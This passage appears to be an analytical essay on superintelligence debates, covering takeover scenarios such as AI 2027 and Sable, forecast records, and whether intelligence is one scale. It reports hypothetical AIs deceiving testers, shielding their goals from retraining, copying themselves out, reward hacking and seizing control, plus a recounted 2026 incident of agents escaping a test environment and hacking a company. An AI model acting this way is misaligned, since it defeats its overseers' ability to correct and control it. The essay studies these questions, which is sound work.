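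The critics are wrong if they mean that a forecast without details is empty, because "Kasparov will win" specifies no moves and a single game can still refute it. But the defenders cannot treat the lack of detail as support, because people would be unable to describe a superintelligence's plans whether one were coming or could never exist. RandomBlue, a program that picks its chess moves at random, is as hard to predict from move to move as Deep Blue, but it plays terribly. Deep Blue differs because it keeps winning, and there are no such results yet for a superintelligence.

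### What people can predict without knowing the moves

The writer of an anonymous post, *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept*, worries about AI but has never found a description that makes the danger feel real. The writer considers the comparison with the chess engine Stockfish too narrow, since listeners must generalise from chess to every human activity. But the writer also rejects the view that the future is "unfathomable". People can make at least four kinds of prediction about a superintelligence without knowing its plans.

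Anyone who knows what a system is trying to achieve can predict the direction of its actions, as with Deep Blue, which was built to win at chess. This kind of prediction is the most informative and the hardest to make about a future AI. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Danaher has some sympathy for the opposite view, that a more intelligent being would be more likely to discover any moral truths that exist and act on them.

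Some resources are useful for almost any goal. An example on LessWrong is a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. A human engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire resources whatever its final goal is. This prediction is more specific than "it will reach its goal", but it is weaker for a machine with a modest goal that it can finish, because the machine soon has all the resources it needs.

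**Physical limits.** A superintelligence could not get around the laws of physics. AI Impacts calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²), enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so no mind could predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. This limits prediction more than control, since anyone can put up walls that guide the ball into a particular hole.

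Limits can also show how much room there is for improvement, but they are easy to misread. Light travels more than 90,000 times as fast as NASA's X-43, one of the fastest aircraft ever built, and the anonymous post cites this as a sign that a greater intelligence could build a faster plane. That may be true, but air resistance would destroy any aircraft long before it came near the speed of light, so aircraft couldn't close most of that gap.

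Barnett and colleagues point out that a wide range separates a powerless system from one that could take over the world. Microsoft, their example of something in between, would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer anyone. AI systems would also pass through this range, giving people time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the decisive test comes only when an AI is strong enough to take over, and that methods that worked on weaker systems must then work on the first try.

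Early signs would be hardest to find in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the machine would deliberately hide them. But deception is a skill, so if AI systems improve gradually, some of them should try to deceive their testers before they are good at it, and the testers should catch them. Bostrom allows for a brief period when a machine has just thought of deceiving people and has not yet hidden the evidence. How long this period lasts depends on the speed of take-off. Repeated failures to find clumsy deception, despite a serious search, would be evidence against the theory if take-off were slow, but would show very little if it took hours.

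### When people cannot say what they want

Even a machine that sincerely tried to help people would face a version of the same problem, because people may lack the concepts to tell it what they want. Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans. An arrangement succeeds only if the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. Conitzer assumes that the gap between a superintelligence and people would be this large.

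In the opening memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. Then a disease spreads through the colonies, and the humans have no idea what to do, because the ants gave them only tasks that ants understand. Conitzer then relaxes the rules. In one version, the humans may study the world in their spare time but still carry out only the old tasks. In another, they may give the ants information but not act for them. They tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In another, they may act on what they have learned, as long as the ants can recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the nest, but they may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

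Giving the humans more freedom creates a different problem. Humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters set up enormous anteater farms, then release the animals beside the ant colonies to spear them. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the usual examples, people realize afterwards that they should have foreseen the problem. But the ants couldn't have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

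Other humans treat the ant hill as sacred but may change anything else. They fill Mars with laboratories and expand across the galaxy to protect the ants, who never learn that other planets exist. The ants might have liked to live on those planets, but that would have required a slightly different ant hill. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be the same ants.

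The argument depends on the assumption that some important choices will remain beyond human understanding, even with patient explanation. Conitzer considers the alternative that AI will surpass people by a smaller margin, so that a talented person could follow it on any single subject after a lifetime of study, and people could still take part in decisions. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human comprehension. The example is less clear than he suggests, because physicists lack an intuitive picture of quantum theory but still use it to make very accurate predictions. People might similarly judge a superintelligence's proposals by their consequences, provided that they could understand those consequences.

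Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI have a more modest machine in mind, perhaps one far better than people at engineering but not at everything. He considers their work valuable, because such a machine could be dangerous long before a true superintelligence existed. He suggests that controlling a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that a really good solution would require answers to all the sensible questions in philosophy. One such question is whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover what is right without human instruction, although people might not like the answer. Conitzer doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Computer scientists know no fast exact method for a large class of problems, but they still find solutions that are good enough to use.

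## Do the detailed takeover stories make the scenario more credible?

Some people who expect machines to take control have responded to demands for detail by describing how it could happen. A vague story seems empty because it doesn't explain the clever moves by which the machine wins, but adding events makes the story seem far-fetched, because each one might not happen.

### Four stories

The takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that still depends on them for improvements. It then becomes better than they are at designing AI, improves itself rapidly and acquires other skills, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. Next it prepares in secret, perhaps by pretending to cooperate while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. Finally, it attacks when it no longer needs secrecy.

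The secret preparation in these stories relies on methods hackers and fraudsters already use, but the rapid self-improvement and the weapons for the final strike require technology nobody has. Bostrom gave only brief examples of the strike because he thought a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any he could describe.

Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a gradual loss of control spread across many systems. People use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want. A police force, for example, can reduce the number of reported crimes without reducing crime. As such systems run more of the economy, people find it harder to understand and correct what is happening. Some systems also happen to develop a tendency to seek influence, and training favours them because they behave well in order to gain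 more of it. Then a war or a disaster disrupts normal life, many systems fail or turn on people at once, and people cannot regain control.

This story doesn't depend on new weapons, and people already know how an organisation can meet a target while defeating the target's purpose. The unknowns are whether training would produce influence-seeking systems without anyone noticing, and whether those systems would all fail together.

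Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. By mid-2027 a fictional company called OpenBrain has automated most of its research, and its progress eventually speeds up tenfold. It then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend.

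The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues and a later system, Consensus-1, appears to be safe. It helps to cure most diseases and end poverty while it fills the land with factories. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers join the project, and OpenBrain switches to a design whose step-by-step reasoning people can read. They catch the misalignment and build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials. *AI 2027* notes that the second ending was harder to write because it was being steered towards a good outcome.

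The first part of *AI 2027* extends things that already exist, such as coding agents, large data centres and rivalry between the United States and China. The later part depends on an AI that can speed up research tenfold and deceive its makers, and on robots that can build an industrial economy within a few years.

The newest of the four stories is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A fictional company sets an AI called Sable to work on hard mathematics problems. Sable has preferences its makers did not intend, and it finds a way to stop further training from removing them. It copies itself to outside computers, obtains money, and hires or deceives people. It later causes a pandemic, which makes the survivors depend on AI for treatment and gives Sable more computing power. It eventually becomes a superintelligence and transforms the planet with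 technology far beyond ours, and nobody survives.

People already copy files, steal money and hire strangers online. But nobody knows whether an AI could protect its own preferences from training, and the technology at the end of the story is pure conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story as an illustration. They were confident of the ending but did not claim to know what steps would lead to it.

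*AI 2027* is the easiest of the four to check, because it gives dates and numbers. AI Futures Project, which published it, has also changed the scenario's assumptions to see what follows. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, a gap closer to that in the real industry at the start of 2026.

### Pinker against the ending of *AI 2027*

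The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that these stories are far-fetched. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his claim that most of the scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he would have liked to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used the phrase as the first heading of his next essay, and under it he quoted the paragraph in which Consensus-1 kills humanity.

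In that essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) compares the ending to a comic song about nuclear war. He adds that Alexander puts the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. The group chose 2027 as the most likely date for AI with general human-level ability, but the extinction in their story comes in 2030.

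Alexander's probability covers every way AI could end humanity, while Pinker's quotation describes only one, so ridiculing that ending does not refute Alexander's figure. A person could give that exact ending one chance in ten thousand and still give extinction one chance in four, if the other routes together were likely enough. The experiments on vivid stories found that people often confuse the probability of one specific story with the probability of the broader outcome.

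But the ending does not support his figure either. If the exact story is very unlikely, nearly all of the one in four chance has to come from other routes, and someone has to give reasons to believe in those. Kokotajlo and colleagues also said their goal was "predictive accuracy", so Pinker can fairly treat the ending as a forecast and ask whether it is believable.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh accepts that a misaligned superintelligence is possible. He objects that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack without being caught.

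Pinker finds the ending absurdly specific, and Kaveh finds it too vague. Both can be right, because the paragraph describes the attack in lurid detail but barely mentions the supply chains. The story partly answers Kaveh's point about secrecy, since Consensus-1 builds its factories in the open while people believe that its makers have solved the alignment problem. It doesn't answer his point about speed, and it raises the political question of whether governments would hand over so much, so quickly, to a system they had only just built.

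### Ten steps or ten routes

People on both sides use simple arithmetic to turn such stories into probabilities. A sceptic lists the steps that a takeover requires. Suppose there are ten, each with an 80% chance of happening, and the takeover fails if any one of them does not happen. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Every step was likely, but the whole story is not.

Someone who fears a takeover lists the routes by which it could happen. Suppose there are ten, each with only a 5% chance of success, and the machine needs just one. The chance that every route fails is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

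1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. Here every route was unlikely, but a takeover is not.

Both calculations assume that the events are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the others. Takeover steps are probably not independent, because a machine that can hide its aims from its testers is also more likely to be good at obtaining money or deceiving a government. Suppose there is an even chance that the machine is very capable, with a 98% chance of success at each step, or less capable, with a 62% chance. The average for a single step is still 80%, but the chance of completing all ten is now about 41%, and nearly all of that comes from the very capable case.

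The routes probably share causes too. They all need a machine with the goal of taking control and the ability to pursue it, so all ten fail if nobody builds one. If there is a 10% chance that such a machine exists, and each route then has a 50% chance of succeeding, each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 40% to about 10%.

If we don't assume independence, the probability that ten steps all happen, when each is 80% likely, can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The probability that at least one of ten routes succeeds, when each has a 5% chance, can be anywhere from 5%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 50%, if no two can both succeed.

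A sceptic can avoid the assumption by asking how likely each step is once all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying those probabilities is always correct, but they are harder to judge. Someone considering the tenth step has to imagine a machine that has already succeeded nine times, which would be more formidable than the one they pictured at the start.

The totals also depend on how finely someone divides the story. Twenty steps at 80% each give about 1%, and twenty routes at 5% each give about 64%. Nobody has measured the 80% or the 5% either, so neither 11% nor 40% is an estimate of the danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental predictions of catastrophe, reasonably asks people to examine the pathways and assumptions behind such seemingly precise figures.

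### A takeover without new science

In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, written when GPT-3 was still a current language model, the blogger José Luis Ricón tried to make a takeover story more believable by removing its least believable parts. He had noticed that writers on AI risk often explain the takeover itself by advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. He found these hard to reason about because they might run into physical limits. He quotes Ben Garfinkel's 2019 complaint that such toy scenarios are hard to connect to anything recognisably plausible.

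Ricón therefore ruled all three out. In his version, the machine descends from today's language models and runs on similar chips. It can't improve itself much, it makes no scientific discovery that transforms its powers, and it can deceive people only as well as the best human con artist. Its remaining advantages are speed, a perfect memory for all public data, and better strategic planning. He suggests imagining a system that can do any mental task a living person can, a hundred times faster.

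He expects such a machine to begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet. It would later need a way to give orders to humans, and plausibly a way to build robots. He concludes that these abilities would pose "plenty of risk", though less than a self-improving machine would.

The result is useful but narrow. Ricón assumes that safety research has failed and that the machine's explicit goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, without addressing whether either would happen. He also builds much of the machine's advantage into its definition, which gives it a "vastly more accurate" picture of the world than a human has, at least in whatever matters for competing over resources.

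Ricón also argues that the outcome depends on the machine's surroundings. A small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London could do little more. A machine is dangerous today because it can rent computers almost anonymously and deal with people who never meet it in person. Ricón infers that people could improve their odds in a conflict by making society harder to attack. This goes against the stories in which a superintelligence always finds another way.

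### Gaps in the basic argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for gaps in the argument that the stories illustrate. She reduced the argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and systems with such goals will then take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually gathering power. She added that somebody may be able to fill a gap she found.

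Grace's first gap is that "pursuing a goal" can mean different things. A system that always acts to maximise one quantity has a reason to control everything that could affect it. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they will still fight over energy if it is scarce. Other systems only tend towards a goal. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for a strange new way to do so.

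Companies want AI that achieves what customers ask for, which favours systems that pursue goals to some degree. But they also want to avoid harmful surprises, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. An AI might therefore plan carefully to make Walmart profitable without trying to take over the world to do it. Since 2022 companies have built many agents that work on their own for long periods. Systems that pursue goals therefore already exist, but this doesn't settle whether they will come to want unlimited control.

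Grace also doubts that an AI's values must match human values perfectly. People's values differ, and most people would not consider a future shaped by someone else's values a catastrophe. So she asks how far the values an AI learns would be from the ones people intend, and how far apart they could safely become.

Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because a future that lacked just one of them, such as a dislike of boredom, could be worthless. Grace answers that a face without a nose looks wrong too. A child drawing from memory might leave the nose out, but programs that learn from many photographs almost never do. An AI that learned human values from examples might also get them nearly right.

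Her comparison works only if the AI adopts the values it learns. She admits that training might accidentally produce a system that understands what people want and only pretends to want it too, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Agent-4 and Sable are both systems of this kind, so her reassurance doesn't apply to either story.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote another year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Published more than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted that chatbots based on language models would become popular. Some advances came sooner than it predicted. It expected AI to match expert humans at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but a program from Meta was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. It also predicted that the internet would divide into separate territories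 under rival systems of AI censorship and propaganda, which has not happened so clearly.

The philosopher Dan Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, thinks the essay "held up surprisingly well". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) contrasts it with a 2022 tournament in which people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it slightly.

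For *AI 2027*, the forecasters marked their own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The results were uneven:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
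- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario had leading companies reach it.
- The growth of computing power was mostly on pace, but AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo added in an update that the figure for July 2026 was nearer 75%, which gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay.

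By November they were far more alarmed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They now expected an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

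This does not invalidate the 75%, which averages many measures, while the five months concern one measure at one company. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Three months earlier, however, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

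The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasters rely on the wrong evidence. He says that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam still calls many of the forecasters' earlier predictions stunningly accurate.

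The record so far is good evidence that Kokotajlo and his colleagues understand how fast AI is improving, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI will take over. The 2021 essay ends before any takeover, and the two endings of *AI 2027* share the same account of 2025. A correct prediction about revenue or coding in 2025 therefore gives equal support to the ending in which everyone dies and the one in which a committee keeps control. To judge which is more likely, people would need evidence about whether advanced systems hide their aims, whether their makers notice in time, and whether people can still stop them.

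In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, coordinated with one another and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as the journalist Jesse Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the attack, so agents can escape their limits and work together without their makers noticing. The incident does not show that the agents wanted power or could have kept it once people responded. According to Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

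Christiano, whose 2019 story was gradual, thinks that a similar incident with a far more capable model could be hard for humanity to recover from. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano expects models to learn to seek high scores in training and to carry that habit into the real world. Mowshowitz adds that a system with a hard enough task might take over whatever does the scoring, then compromise the whole company to avoid being caught, and finally seize wider control to protect what it had gained. He suspects that many people doubt an incident could grow like this, and he lists ways the sequence could stop early. For example, the system might get its reward and stop there, or people might notice while they could still undo the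 damage.

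## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep rising?

People who tell stories about AI takeover usually picture intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom, then mice, chimpanzees and humans, and a superintelligence far above them all. This assumes that all these minds can be ranked on a single scale, and several critics deny that such a scale exists.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly compared ranking minds on a single ladder to the outdated picture of evolution as a climb towards humanity. He expected engineers to build many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some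 things and worse at others, because improving one ability usually means giving up some of another.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a human body and upbringing. People also owe most of their abilities to the language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. He concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach their limits.

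Chollet does think people can compare systems. He later proposed measuring intelligence by "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is how well a system learns new tasks, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. A high score on a familiar task may only reflect a lot of practice. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* praises this definition because a reader can examine its assumptions.

Pinker sees a mind as a set of mechanisms that solve some problems well and others badly. No mind could work out everything by thought alone, because knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment.

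### Pinker and Aaronson on a faster Einstein

In an essay published in Scott Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Steven Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy is intelligent if the player wants to win but stupid if the player wants to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

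One reader objected that Pinker had confused a strategy with the player who thinks of it. The same player can learn both sets of rules, drive a car and look after a baby.

Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but he offered the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity less than four days later, since the two theories were ten years apart. Aaronson then added equally fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others. He thought almost anyone would call this group superintelligent, so he saw whether people can build a superintelligence as an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

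Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein struggled to accept quantum physics, and he thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A machine that gave the same political advice in seconds would be no wiser than he was.

Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If a theory is a string of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ possible theories, and each extra digit doubles the search. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a machine that searched blindly a thousand times faster could handle theories only about ten digits longer in the same time. Aaronson answered that his machine would have Einstein's own talent for finding promising theories as well as the extra speed, so it would not be searching blindly.

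This answer works for the example, but it doesn't settle how much the extra speed would add. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose comments appear in *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Vinge had similarly doubted that running a dog's mind faster would lead it to a human insight. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein might produce general relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about what would come next. Aaronson conceded that a thousand years of Einstein might add little, although he considered that a radical claim.

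A month later, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker granted that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it. He compared it to Superman's powers, which anyone can describe although no single biological mechanism could provide them all. Aaronson pointed out that this changed the dispute from whether superintelligence can be defined to whether it is possible. A perpetual motion machine is also easy to describe, but physics forbids it, whereas no known law forbids a mind better than a human one. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and evolution did not select for skill at advanced mathematics.

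Pinker also warned against forecasting technology from imagination alone. In the 1960s people predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but would be very hard to build and hardly worth the trouble. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked what these abilities had in common, yet a general-purpose computer now does them all.

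In an interview discussed in *steven pinker on chatgpt and agi feb 2023* (2023), Steven Pinker said that people will probably always have devices that exceed humans "in some challenges and not in others". This is a forecast about what engineers will achieve, and evidence could prove it wrong. It does not show that the idea of a superintelligence is confused.

### A formal measure, and the theorem against it

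Pinker had complained that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had also collected about 70 definitions from experts, no two of which quite agreed, according to *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Their own definition is close to Pinker's, except that they add up an agent's success across many environments:

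Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer program could generate. K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. For example, an environment that needs a 10-digit program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of one that needs a 13-digit program.

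The formula gives any agent a single score, even if its mind consists of many separate mechanisms. However, no general method can calculate K, so nobody can work out an exact score. K also depends on the programming language. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that choosing a strange enough language can bring almost any strategy close to the top score. The score is also an average, so an agent with a higher score than a squirrel may still be worse at finding acorns.

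Chollet's main mathematical argument against general intelligence relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert proved the theorem for prediction in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997.

For example, if each of three days can be wet or dry, there are eight possible sequences. Two forecasters see the weather on the first two days and predict the third. One always predicts the same weather as on the second day, and the other always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight sequences, and no cleverer forecaster could do better. But real weather tends to persist, so sequences in which a day resembles the one before are more common, and the forecaster who predicts no change does better.

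The theorem treats all possible sequences as equally likely, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Among long strings of binary digits, fewer than one in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. But the real world has many patterns. Objects keep their shape, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works for sheep and stars. A mind that uses these regularities better can do better at a very wide range of real tasks.

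If the theorem ruled out a mind broadly superior to humans, it would also rule out humans being broadly superior to earthworms, as Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 reply to Chollet. Kelly's point about trade-offs still holds, because any real machine has limited memory and energy and may have to give up some of one ability for another. But the theorem doesn't establish how large these trade-offs must be.

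### Why test scores rise together

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, noticed that Pinker himself defends the best-known evidence for a single scale of intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have found the same pattern in a wide range of mental tests. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor or g, accounts for much of the variation in scores across these tests.

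In a simple case, someone gives k tests to many people, and every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that the scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise in exact proportion. The share of all the variation that one dimension can explain is then

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Pinker is right that a statistician can always extract one main component from correlated scores, but that component isn't always large. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, it explains (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46%, of the variance in scores, which is typical of human results. If the ten tests are unrelated, it explains only 10%.

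Pinker accepts g as a measure of differences between people but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work or show whether anyone could build a supercar. Simple programs have also outdone people on parts of IQ tests since the 1970s. They could recall long strings of digits perfectly but were useless for almost everything else. We can infer something about a person from a good memory for digits because it tends to accompany other abilities, but in those programs it did not.

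Richard Hanania, a political commentator who exchanged emails with Pinker on the subject, suggested that defending g against bad objections for so long may have misled people into imagining one linear scale of intelligence that covers all species and machines.

Some evidence covers several species. Alexander cites research that found a general factor in rats, and a 2011 comparison of primate species by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland. Reader and colleagues counted scientific reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and learning from others, and adjusted for how much each species had been studied. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. This supports the ordinary view that chimpanzees are cleverer than lemurs. But the researchers chose behaviours that people already regard as intelligent, and a list that began with remembering where acorns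 are buried might have produced a different ranking.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported a stronger pattern in language models. They collected the scores of nearly 80 openly available models on benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 80% of the variation in the scores, and three combinations together accounted for about 97%. Alexander describes the 80% as applying to any benchmark, but it is the share for all the benchmarks together, and the share for an individual benchmark can be higher or lower. Epoch AI now uses a similar approach for its Epoch Capabilities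 Index, which gives each model a single score.

The same training made models better at many things at once, which counts against Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets. Ruan and colleagues also fitted their curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones quite accurately.

This pattern tells us much less about a superintelligence. The models all learned in much the same way from similar text, and the larger ones learned more of everything in it. Adding the chess program Stockfish, which plays better than any human but can't answer a question in English, would weaken the pattern.

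A shared cause can also stop having the same effect outside the range tested. Between the ages of five and fifteen, vocabulary and running speed rise together because both increase with age, but adults keep learning words long after they begin to run more slowly. Someone with data only on children would find a strong general factor and might wrongly conclude that people of sixty run faster than people of twenty. Similarly, more computing power might keep improving an AI's mathematics after its judgment of people had stopped improving.

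### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

In his open letter to Alexander in September 2026, Pinker again objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull people, to clever people and finally to an all-knowing machine. Alexander replied that his own argument relies only on the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans.

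Alexander also reminded Pinker of earlier forecasts. In 2022 critics mocked GPT-3 for failing to add one trophy to two others, and Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, but GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker has conceded part of this, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on his letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. His view of the mind did not strictly imply those forecasts, but he used it to support them, so their failure makes it a less reliable guide to what AI will do next.

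Alexander also made concessions, saying that he expects progress to level off eventually and that today's systems are "spiky", meaning far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. But he argues that if they keep improving, they will in time be better than people even at their weakest tasks.

Steady improvement alone doesn't show that intelligence can keep rising. Sprinters have kept lowering the 100-metre world record, but nobody expects one to run the distance in five seconds. Alexander answers that nobody has a good argument for placing the limit just short of human ability. In chess, the limit is clearly above human level, since Stockfish easily beats Magnus Carlsen. For many other tasks, nobody knows where the limit is, so Alexander cannot assume that it is always above human level either.

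Pinker continued the argument in his November essay. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) summarizes his view as the claim that intelligence is "a mechanism, not an elixir", and she asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" She finds that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that they disagree only about what kind of thing it is.

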